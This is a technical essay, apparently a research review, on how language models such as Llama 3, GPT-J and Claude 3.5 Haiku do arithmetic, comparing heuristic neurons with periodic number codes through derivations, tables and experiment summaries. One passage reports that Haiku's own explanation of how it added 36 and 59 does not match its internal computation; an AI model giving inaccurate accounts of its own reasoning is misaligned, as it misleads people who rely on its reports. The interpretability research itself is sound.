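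The published labels can't settle the matter, because labels for rules about the result depend on what a neuron promotes as well as when it fires. A neuron that fired equally in all three bands but promoted only the numbers from 150 to 180 would still get a nearly perfect score for that range. On activations alone it would score only about a third, because 4,216 of the 12,648 subtractions with results in the three bands have results in that range.

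A better test would look at preactivations, because the cutoff can hide a copy of the main band that is still visible there as a smaller bump. For Llama 3, the test would include both readings that the neuron multiplies. Bumps 100 above and below the main band would support a periodic reading. Their absence would suggest a gate like the one just described or some other non-periodic source.

The tokens that neurons promote already offer some evidence. The top ten for neuron 2919 are 164, 163, 464, 363, 63, 063, 364, 963, 263 and 663. All end in 63 or 64, and they come from seven different hundreds, counting 63 and 063 together. A period-100 wave with a peak between 63 and 64 would produce this pattern.

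By contrast, the top ten for neuron 9208, in the same layer, all lie between 250 and 259, so it must carry information about the hundreds. Within that group, however, the order is 254, 255, 253, 256, 250, 257, 252, 251, 258, 259. Apart from 250, the logits fall steadily on both sides of 254.5, which is where a wave for "tens digit 5" would be centred. A neuron that registered only the digits 2 and 5 would not be expected to favour 254 over 259.

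A third example fits less well. Neuron 12521 in layer 21 has the label "result 150 to 180" for multiplications. Its top ten include 170, 162, 171 and 169, but no number 100 above or below this range. They also include 16 and 17, the first two digits of 160 and 170. This neuron's output seems to depend partly on how numbers are written.

### Crude neurons with an exact total

So far each neuron has needed a well-placed cutoff. A group of neurons can do without one. Take *N* neurons that all read the same period *T* and have no cutoff above zero, so that each fires over half of the circle. Space their peaks evenly around the circle, and let each neuron promote every token in proportion to how close that token's angle is to the neuron's own peak. If θₛ is the angle of the result, θₓ that of a candidate token *x* and φⱼ the peak of neuron *j*, the group adds this to the logit of *x*:

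Σⱼ max(0, cos(θₛ − φⱼ)) · cos(θₓ − φⱼ) ≈ (*N*/4) · cos(2π(*x* − *s*)/*T*)

The formula follows from pairing each neuron with the one on the opposite side of the circle. Only one of the two fires. When the opposite neuron fires, its activation is −cos(θₛ − φⱼ) and its effect on the token is −cos(θₓ − φⱼ). The minus signs cancel, so whichever neuron fires, the pair contributes cos(θₛ − φⱼ) · cos(θₓ − φⱼ), as if there were no ReLU. There are *N*/2 pairs, and the average of this product over evenly spaced peaks is half of cos(θₓ − θₛ). The formula is exact when *N* is even and at least four.

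With ten neurons and a period of 10, each neuron peaks at one last digit. For "226 - 68", five of them fire:

| Neuron's peak | Activation for 158 | Added to tokens ending in 8 | Added to tokens ending in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | **2.50** | **2.02** |

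No single neuron in this group identifies the last digit, since the one that peaks at 8 also fires for 6, 7, 9 and 0. But the group's total is highest for 8 and follows a cosine exactly.

The labelling procedure would still give this neuron a perfect score for "ends in 8", because all its strongest responses are to results that end in 8. A set of neurons with clear digit labels could therefore be a group of this kind.

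Such a group would also respond to knockouts much as a bag of rules would. If an experimenter removes only the neuron that peaks at 8, tokens that end in 8 still score highest. If the experimenter also removes the neuron that peaks at 7, tokens that end in 9 score 0.96 and those that end in 8 score 0.85, so the last digit is wrong. Removing neurons that peak far from 8 has no effect, since they weren't firing.

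In this derivation, the effects of the ReLU cancel within each pair, so a linear map from the result's angle to the logits could replace the whole group. Every label would be accurate, but the group wouldn't need any rules, because it would only be converting a result that earlier layers had already computed.

The exact shape of the responses matters little, so sharp rules and smooth waves can be interchangeable in the same computation. If each neuron were on over its half of the circle and off elsewhere, the total would be about (*N*/π) · cos(2π(*x* − *s*)/*T*), with the same peak. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a related result for modular addition. Idealised networks built from square waves, cosine waves or a mixture of the two almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows.

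*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes trained networks as taking a majority vote. Each neuron's contribution is biased by its own frequency and phase, but when these are diverse enough across neurons, the total approximates a function that singles out the correct sum. A bag of heuristics could also be described as a majority vote, but the neurons here differ from one another systematically, in frequency and phase.

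### When the nonlinearity does the adding

The group just described starts from the angle of the result, so it doesn't show where that angle comes from. Work on small networks shows how similar neurons can also carry out the addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm. In that algorithm, the MLP receives a point at half the angle of the sum and doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this by running the MLP on every possible input, but hadn't explained how its neurons do it.

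Yip and colleagues examined the weights of the 512 neurons in their main model and found that each neuron works mostly with one frequency. For most neurons, that frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in preactivation. The neuron almost always writes to the logits at the same frequency, but its output phase is twice its input phase. For one frequency, a line of slope 2 fits the phases with an *R*² above 0.99.

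These are the ingredients of a known integral. For a frequency *k* and a candidate answer *c*,

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ runs once around the circle. The network has a finite number of neurons, so it computes a sum instead of an integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and its activation and output weight set the height. This is numerical integration, the method of estimating an area by adding up narrow strips.

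Without the ReLU, the integral would be zero. A rectified cosine contains a component at double the original frequency, and the doubled output phases select that component. Each neuron fires on roughly half of the possible sums, so it looks much like a neuron in the group that only converts a finished result. An activation plot of a single neuron therefore can't show whether its group adds or only reads out an answer. The groups differ in how the input and output phases are related across their neurons.

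Yip and colleagues tested their interpretation by using it to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on every pair of inputs. The bounds were meaningful, and the pattern held in another 150 transformers. The Pizza algorithm fails for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and they explained that the networks compensate by using a secondary frequency, twice the main one.

The phases don't need careful spacing either. In the main model, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as irregular as random placement. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that random phases are enough in a closely related network. Each ReLU neuron gets one random phase for *a* and an independent one for *b*, and its output phase is the sum of the two. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives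 the correct sum modulo an odd prime tends to 1.

That construction also suggests a source for the products that the Clock algorithm needs. When a ReLU acts on the sum of two waves, one in *a* and one in *b*, the result includes a component that depends on their product, and the output phases select it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the relation between the two phases determines the shape of the representation. If every neuron has matching phases for *a* and *b*, the preactivations lie on a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the preactivations lie on a torus, which keeps the angles of both operands.

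This work shows that a layer of neurons can compute an exact sum even though each neuron looks like a rough rule on its own, and that the evidence for this is in the pattern across neurons. It does not show that a language model adds in the same way. The small networks learned only modular addition, and each of their neurons has essentially one frequency, whereas the neurons in GPT-J need several.

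### Scoring the candidates for 158

Suppose Llama3-8B had one such group for each of the helix's four periods, all of equal strength. The logit of a candidate *x* for "226 - 68" would then be proportional to the sum of cos(2π(*x* − 158)/*T*) over the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The last column repeats the totals from the earlier example with four rules (150 to 180, units digit 8, tens digit 5, and even).

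| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Wave total | Rule total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** | **4** |
| 258 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 148 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 3 |
| 157 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 2 |

Both schemes give 158 the highest score, but they differ in which wrong answers score almost as high. The waves give 148 and 168 the same score because both are 10 away from 158. The rules give 168 a higher score than 148 because only 168 lies in the range from 150 to 180. In the wave scheme, 157 scores much lower even though it is next to 158, because three of the four periods separate numbers by their last digit.

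158 leads 148 and 168 by only 0.19. If each group had 40 neurons, the common factor would be 10 and the lead 1.9 logits, so 148 would still be about 15% as probable as 158. With 100 neurons per group, this would fall to less than 1%. Adding periods also widens the lead. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that probes for Llama-3.1-8B also reliably recover periods of 20 and 50. With those two added, 158 scores 6, and the only other numbers below 1,000 that score more than 3.5 also end in 58.

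The tie with 258 remains, because all six periods divide 100 exactly. Only a longer wave, the linear term or a separate source of information about the hundreds can break it. In an experiment in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, this information seems to be missing. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August by first computing 6 + 8. The researchers copied the part of its internal state that represents this sum into an ordinary addition prompt. This raised the probability of 14, as expected, but also that of 114, which was occasionally higher.

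The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it counts months, because those sums are always small. A periodic code predicts this result when nothing else distinguishes numbers that the code represents identically. A bag of heuristics would also predict it if the heuristics were digit rules, but not if each one referred to a particular range.

### Firing sets as approximate cosets

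McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of overlapping rules in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the Clock, the Pizza and simpler networks are all versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the original theorem, remainders can identify a number. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both sets. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced sets a coset. The theorem applies here because 91 is 7 times 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor.

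If a neuron's frequency divides the modulus, the neuron can detect a coset exactly. In addition modulo 66, for example, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at all multiples of 6. A suitable bias can make the neuron fire only on that coset, just as the cutoff does for "ends in 8".

Modulo 67, a prime number, the wave never repeats exactly. But numbers that are 6 apart differ by only 1/67 of a turn, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, and its response weakens with each further step of 6. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. They prove that if a first-layer neuron has a single frequency, it fires on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Neurons in later layers respond to combinations of these sets.

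The network adds up the waves, as in the table for 158, rather than literally finding the intersection. The correct answer gets the highest score because it is near the peak of every wave. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their theorem, with a modulus of 1,000, seven randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With a modulus of a million, thirteen are enough.

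McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also replaced the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. In ordinary MLP networks, they could do this in every layer and keep 100% accuracy, but in transformers the later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. Nobody has reported an equivalent test for the labels of heuristic neurons.

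Several heuristic types are approximate cosets under this definition, if we treat the numbers from 0 to 999 as a circle. "Even" and "ends in 8" are exact cosets. A range such as 150 to 180 is an approximate coset with a step of 1, and "tens digit 5" is a run of ten neighbouring cosets with a step of 100. In the example where four rules single out 158, the rules pick out the intersection of such sets.

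This lets us describe both accounts in the same terms, but the definition of an approximate coset is loose. An approximate coset can be a short run or almost the whole circle, and any neuron whose preactivation is a single wave will fire on one, whatever the network does with it. The paper's informative finding is that single waves fit the neurons so well. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, and they don't know how many neurons each frequency needs. Their argument makes it plausible that a bag of heuristics could be a systematic procedure, but whether this is true of Llama3-8B depends on whether its neurons cover the phases and periods as evenly as those in the small networks.

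### Rules that resist translation

The remainders after division by 3, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13 are the clearest obstacle to this reading. The numbers 0, 100 and 200 occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 100, but they leave remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3. No function of those circles alone can track such remainders across the hundreds. A period of 10/3 is close to 3, but the two waves are half a cycle out of step after 15 numbers, so a neuron with that period couldn't be labelled a division-by-3 heuristic by accident.

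Llama3-8B could have extra circles for these remainders. *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on sums of numbers up to 100, and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. But the examples for 8 and 13 come from subtraction and multiplication, which those probes didn't cover.

The tokens these neurons promote don't look periodic either. A period-13 wave would promote all multiples of 13 equally, but six of the top ten tokens for neuron 9988 are also multiples of 7. Nine of the top ten for neuron 1647, labelled "divisible by 8", are multiples of 32. Both neurons seem to promote numbers with many small factors. This may be because such numbers often appear as products in the training text, in which case the neurons' behaviour would be closer to memorisation than to a periodic code.

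Only some operations allow a rule about identical operands to be restated as a rule about the result. In subtraction, equal operands always give 0, so neuron 8806 can be a rule about the result. In addition, 45 + 45 and 40 + 50 have the same result, so a neuron that separates them needs information about *a* − *b*. Waves in *a* − *b* would provide it, since they all peak when the operands are equal, but the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons has no terms in *a* − *b*.

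In division, a neuron that reads several waves at once might well fire on an irregular set of results such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. But enough waves can fit almost any small set, so a successful fit would be weak evidence that the neuron reads waves. The helix is also a poorer description of numbers in tasks like this. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on whole-number division by 5, the helix restored 4.55 units of the correct answer's logit and a PCA fit of the same size restored 5.24. For multiplication by 1.5, the figures were 5.16 and 6.65.

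Some neurons follow a rule only most of the time, like the one that fires for most subtractions with an even first operand but not for "226 - 68". A neuron that read only the period-2 wave would respond identically to all even numbers, so it couldn't make this exception. If it also read a weaker wave in the second operand, it would fall below its cutoff whenever that wave was low. Its failures would then recur at regular intervals as the second operand grows. Failures with other causes need not follow this pattern, so anyone with the activation plots could check for it.

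Other neurons appear to depend on a number's first digits. One example is the first-layer neuron that responds to numbers near 17 and 170. Neuron 12469 in layer 19, which has no label, may be another. The ten tokens it promotes most include 3, 333, 344, 4, 444, 445 and 456. A few waves cannot be combined to pick out both 4 and 444 while leaving out most of the numbers between them.

That neuron belongs to the roughly 9% of important neurons, or about 290 per operation, that got no label. The periodic account could have an advantage here, because a mixture of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* can produce a pattern no one would recognise in a plot. If the helix formula fitted these neurons as well as it fits the labelled ones, they would no longer look like unexplained exceptions. If it failed, neither account would cover them.

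## What do studies of both neurons and number geometry find?

Examining neurons and number vectors in the same model makes it easier to tell whether heuristic neurons read a periodic number code. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues) did this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, starting with the vectors that represent a sum and working down to 28 neurons that help produce it. A year earlier, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) followed the sum 36 + 59 through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. It studied learned units instead of neurons, and its findings look much more like a set of rules.

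### Months that turn into numbers

Llama-3.1-8B can answer "What month is six months after August?" According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the model adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though its vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle, where it could move six places round from August.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle, where passing December would be no harder than any other step. In tests with offsets of up to 24 months, it got every answer right when the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% right when they added up to more than 12.

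To find where the sum forms, the researchers used interchange interventions, a kind of activation patching that swaps only part of a vector. Suppose that *k* of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream carry the starting month, and that **R** is a matrix with these *k* directions as its columns. If **h** is the vector in one prompt and **h**′ the vector in another, the patched vector is

**h** + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**′ − **R**ᵀ**h**)

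This replaces the part of **h** that lies in the chosen subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. An optimiser finds the directions by adjusting **R**, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap has the intended effect. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. The score is the share of new prompt pairs on which the model gives the intended answer.

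At the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the offset worked 98% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the whole answer worked 85% of the time. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. This single MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into something that determines the answer. In plain additions, swapping the result after the MLP worked 97% of the time, but swapping one operand before it worked only 62 to 64% of the time.

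The optimiser searches for any directions that change the answer, so it could find some that the model doesn't normally use. Testing on new pairs of prompts doesn't rule this out. The subspaces also worked when the researchers copied their contents from one task to another. This is stronger evidence that the model normally uses them, because that experiment played no part in their training.

When the researchers copied the contents from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model tended to answer February. Across such sums, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. The researchers also copied from month questions into ordinary additions. More than 60% of the time, the model then gave the sum of the month question's two inputs or that sum plus 100, and the copying never made a month's name more likely. Month questions with sums of 3 and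 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers.

The model also gave the correct sum in 63% of copying interventions on month questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. In these cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. The copied sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing which fitted, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They base their claim that weekday questions use the same mechanism mainly on the neurons described below.

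### Why 14 comes with 114

The answers that are 100 too high are the echo mentioned earlier, in which 114 becomes more likely along with 14, perhaps because calendar sums never need the hundreds. The gap of 100 is also evidence about which periods survive the copying. A code with periods of 2, 5 and 10 repeats every 10 numbers, so it would confuse 14 with 24. Adding a period of 20 would make it repeat every 20 numbers, and adding 50 as well would make it repeat every 100. We would therefore expect an echo at 114 if the copying preserves periods up to 50 but no reliable information about the hundreds.

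The measurements for hours fit this well. The subspace for hours overlaps with the directions for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and much less with those for period 100. A period of 100 couldn't separate 14 from 114 anyway, because they differ by exactly 100.

Weekdays fit less well. They show the same echo, but their subspace overlaps mainly with periods 2, 5 and 10, which on their own would also produce echoes at 24 and 34. Either the patch must also carry some other information about size, or such information must remain in the addition prompt that receives the patch. Size information in the prompt could also explain why the study reports an echo at 114 and not at 214, since the operands went up to 100 and no answer exceeded 200. If so, 114 should be most likely when the addition's own answer is over 100, but the researchers don't report whether it is.

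### Steering months with waves from addition

The researchers next tested whether the model uses the waves themselves. They had trained a pair of linear probes for each period on plain additions, one to predict the sine of the sum's angle and the other its cosine. They then used the probe directions to change the angles in calendar questions. For example, "four months after March" has a sum of 7, so setting every angle to match 6 should change the answer from July to June.

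On average across prompts, the probability moved to the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes' training data contained no calendar questions, so they can't have learned a pattern specific to months. This is good evidence that later layers read the sum partly from these directions.

However, the researchers had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the original ones. Even then, the change hardly affected "three months after January", although it worked for most targets with "seven months after January". They conclude that the Fourier features in layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Waves that strong are also far outside the model's normal range. The experiment shows that later layers respond correctly to these directions, but not that the directions carry the whole sum at their usual strength.

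### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

To find the neurons that produce the sum, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's value vector lies in the subspace for the result. If **d** is the value vector, the score is

‖**R**ᵀ**d**‖ / ‖**d**‖

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to this subspace. The subspace covers 16 of 4,096 directions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28 selected for addition.

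They then set either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer to zero:

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in layer 18 zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, operands 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |

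Removing 28 neurons impaired addition far more than removing the thousands of others in the same layer. This is a stricter test than the usual one, which removes an equal number of random neurons. But both tests leave every other layer intact, and the model still solves almost a quarter of additions without the 28, so they can't be its only way of reaching an answer.

The 28 neurons were also periodic. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all additions with the same result, the average rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's value vector lined up best with the probe directions for that same period. These periods are unlikely to be a product of the search, because the researchers selected the neurons without using the Fourier probes, and grouping the neurons by the similarity of their value vectors gave the same clusters.

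The set of 28 neurons may lack some with long periods. When only these 28 remained active in layer 18, most of the additional errors occurred on problems with two large operands.

Some of these neurons resemble heuristics. Neuron 8409, from the period-10 cluster, responds to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", where one input ends in 6 and the other in 7. Two others depend on whether numbers are odd or even. Removing just that pair moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The redundant "even" rule in the earlier example with 158 likewise widened the correct answer's lead over its neighbours.

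### Multiplying one wave by another

The step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J requires products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). A gated neuron in Llama 3 can compute such a product directly, because it multiplies two values it computes from its input vector.

On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input through the gate and mainly the other through the second reading. In neuron 8887, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second reading responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore implements a rule about a pair of remainders by multiplying two waves with a period of 5.

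A small calculation with invented neurons shows how few could be enough. Llama's gate passes one reading, *x*, through the SiLU function before multiplying it by the other reading, *y*. SiLU mostly suppresses negative values, but SiLU(*x*) − SiLU(−*x*) is exactly *x*. Two neurons with the same value vector and opposite signs on both readings therefore give

SiLU(*x*) · *y* + SiLU(−*x*) · (−*y*) = *xy*

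The Clock needs four products per period (cosine times cosine, sine times sine and the two mixed ones), so eight neurons can add two angles exactly. A standard shortcut for multiplying complex numbers reduces the number of neurons to six. Llama-3.1-8B has six period-5 neurons among the 28, so the set could be large enough, although nothing shows that its neurons follow this design.

The researchers do show that neurons with the same period contribute jointly to the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", they drew each neuron's value vector as an arrow, scaled by its activation. In each cluster with period 2, 5, 10 or 20, the arrows summed to one pointing close to the angle for 22. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

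This supplies part of the missing step, but the evidence is stronger for clock times than for sums. In plain additions, both readings of all 28 neurons respond to both operands. Multiplying such readings still gives the products the Clock needs, along with unwanted terms such as cos²(*wa*) that other neurons would have to cancel. The low success rate for swapping single operands also suggests that the model has partly combined the operands before this MLP. The researchers don't test whether the neurons' combined output depends on *a* − *b*, the test Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

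The result also comes from a different model than GPT-J. GPT-J's neurons have no gates, so it must compute products another way. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that gates were why the helix of the sum fitted Llama3.1-8B less well. In layer 18, though, the gates seem to do the multiplication that their account requires.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues used units called features instead. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs with 30 million features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as a neuron does, but it can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training rewards the network for matching the MLPs' outputs and penalises it for activating many features at once. About 235 features are active on a typical token.

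For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output. To interpret the features for addition, they plot each one's activation at the "=" position on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

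In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, the graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

| Stage | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | ends in 9 | near 59 |
| What to add | a number ending in 9 | a number near 57 |
| Lookup table | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | a number near 36 plus one near 60 |
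| Result | ends in 5 | near 92 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and no separate step carries the 1 from 6 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

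The third row contains what the researchers call lookup-table features. The feature for 6 + 9 is like one entry in the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. It and the feature for 7 + 8 both promote numbers ending in 5. This memorisation is very compact, because the last digits need only 55 entries if the order of the operands doesn't matter.

The model needs this intermediate stage because a feature can't detect "the result is 5" in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is the sum of one part that depends on the first operand and one that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both totals contain the same four parts. If a feature with a threshold of zero fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which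 equals 5. A feature can detect a particular pair of operands, though, and a later feature can collect all the pairs that give 5.

The same restriction applies to ordinary neurons that receive the operands separately. It helps answer a question the bag-of-heuristics account left open, namely how a neuron can respond to a range of results without already having done the arithmetic. In GPT-J or Pythia, an earlier layer would have to combine the operands. A gated neuron in Llama 3 can avoid the restriction because it multiplies two readings, so the same calculation may take fewer layers in that model.

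### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the result "near 92" mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, the result of adding 9 and 9 for the last digit and keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

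Suppressing the operands' rough-size features had the opposite effect, weakening the size path without affecting the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are separable. Similarly, GPT-2-XL made different kinds of errors depending on whether Zhou and colleagues removed its long or short waves.

In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6 + 9 feature also fires in academic references. In one, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The text contains no explicit addition, so Haiku, like Llama-3.1-8B with months, seems to reuse one addition mechanism in very different contexts.

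Haiku's account of its method doesn't match the graph. When asked how it got 95, it said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are their successes. Anthropic adds in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. For Haiku, the transcoder's error in reproducing the MLP outputs was 21.7% on a normalised scale. Even a transcoder with no error could compute those outputs by different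 steps from the MLP's.

The interventions reduce that worry, but they are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They could predict the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much less well after many layers. The graphs also can't show why attention heads move the information they do.

### Rules, waves or both?

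The 28 Llama neurons fit both the heuristic and the geometric descriptions. Neuron 8887, for example, follows a rule about two remainders, and its value vector adds to a wave with the matching period. These neurons show that the connection between heuristics and number geometry, previously only a mathematical possibility, occurs in a language model.

Haiku's features look more like rules. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, but call the result a "Graph of Heuristics" because some rules feed into others. They also see a link to the Clock, because the features amount to high- and low-precision versions of a method that works separately at each period. Some important features don't fit this description, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95. These features resemble the Llama3-8B neurons that seem to respond to a number's first digits.

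The transcoder may also make the computation look more rule-like than it is. A wave with a period of 10 is positive for about half of all numbers, so a feature that carried it would be active on about half of all sums. Because training penalizes active features, the penalty would be smaller if the transcoder divided the circle into ten sections with one feature for each, and those features would look like ten last-digit rules. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They also suspect that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are by-products of a periodic representation.

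A Fourier probe has the opposite bias, because it can only detect waves. The selection of the 28 neurons avoids both biases, so their periodicity is the best evidence in either study that waves are part of the mechanism. Nobody has reported a similar search in Haiku, and outside researchers can't run one because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights.

### From 28 neurons to thousands

Even if all 28 neurons had counterparts among the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues analysed for each operation in Llama3-8B, they would make up less than 1% of that set. These few neurons could still be where the model combines the operands. In that case, layers 16 and 17 would supply information about the operands, layer 18 would combine it, and the roughly 2,600 important neurons in later layers would turn the sum into an answer.

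This would fit the published labels, which place rules about single operands in layers 16 and 17 and nearly all rules about results in layer 21 or later. It would also resemble the division between building and reading the sum in GPT-J. But the two Llama studies used different releases of the model and selected neurons differently. One chose them by their effect on the answer, the other by the direction they write in. Neither study reports how much the two sets of neurons overlap. Someone could test for a connection by changing the waves that the 28 neurons write and checking whether the later heuristic neurons switch on and off as their labels predict.

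Both detailed circuits also cover only addition. The calendar questions always counted forwards, so they don't show how Llama-3.1-8B would find the month four months before July or subtract 68 from 226. The researchers also didn't study how the model converts 14 into February.

Another model of the same size might also add differently, since the networks that Fu and colleagues trained on single-token sums didn't consistently develop a periodic code. Fu and colleagues explain that when an answer takes more than one token, the network must compute each three-digit token as a sum modulo 1,000, and learning such sums leads it to represent numbers on circles.

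## Which errors and limits does each account predict?

Different methods of arithmetic should produce different errors, so a model's mistakes can help test the two accounts. If Llama3-8B adds up heuristics, it should fail on problems where the matching neurons fire weakly or promote the wrong tokens. These failures could be unevenly spread across the range of operands, and the wrong answer should still fit most of the active rules. So in the earlier example with four invented rules, 168 would be a more likely mistake than 157.

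If a model reads its answer from a helix, the size of the error should depend on which period it misreads. An error in the period-100 angle would typically leave the last digit correct and shift the answer by 10 or 20. Without information about the hundreds, the model would be off by 100, as when 114 became more likely along with 14.

These predictions overlap. A bag of heuristics with reliable last-digit rules and unreliable range rules would also give answers that are off by 10, so telling the accounts apart requires evidence of how the model produced its wrong answers, not just a list of them.

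### Weak support in Llama3-8B

With operands up to 300, Llama3-8B solves nearly all additions and subtractions, but only 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the failures. Too few heuristics might apply to a problem, or those that apply might give the correct answer too little support, because their neurons don't fire or their value vectors barely promote the correct token. The researchers tested these explanations by comparing 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

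Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, which is evidence against a shortage of heuristics as the cause of its errors. These neurons' total contribution to the correct token was slightly higher for the prompts it got right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the correct answer poorly.

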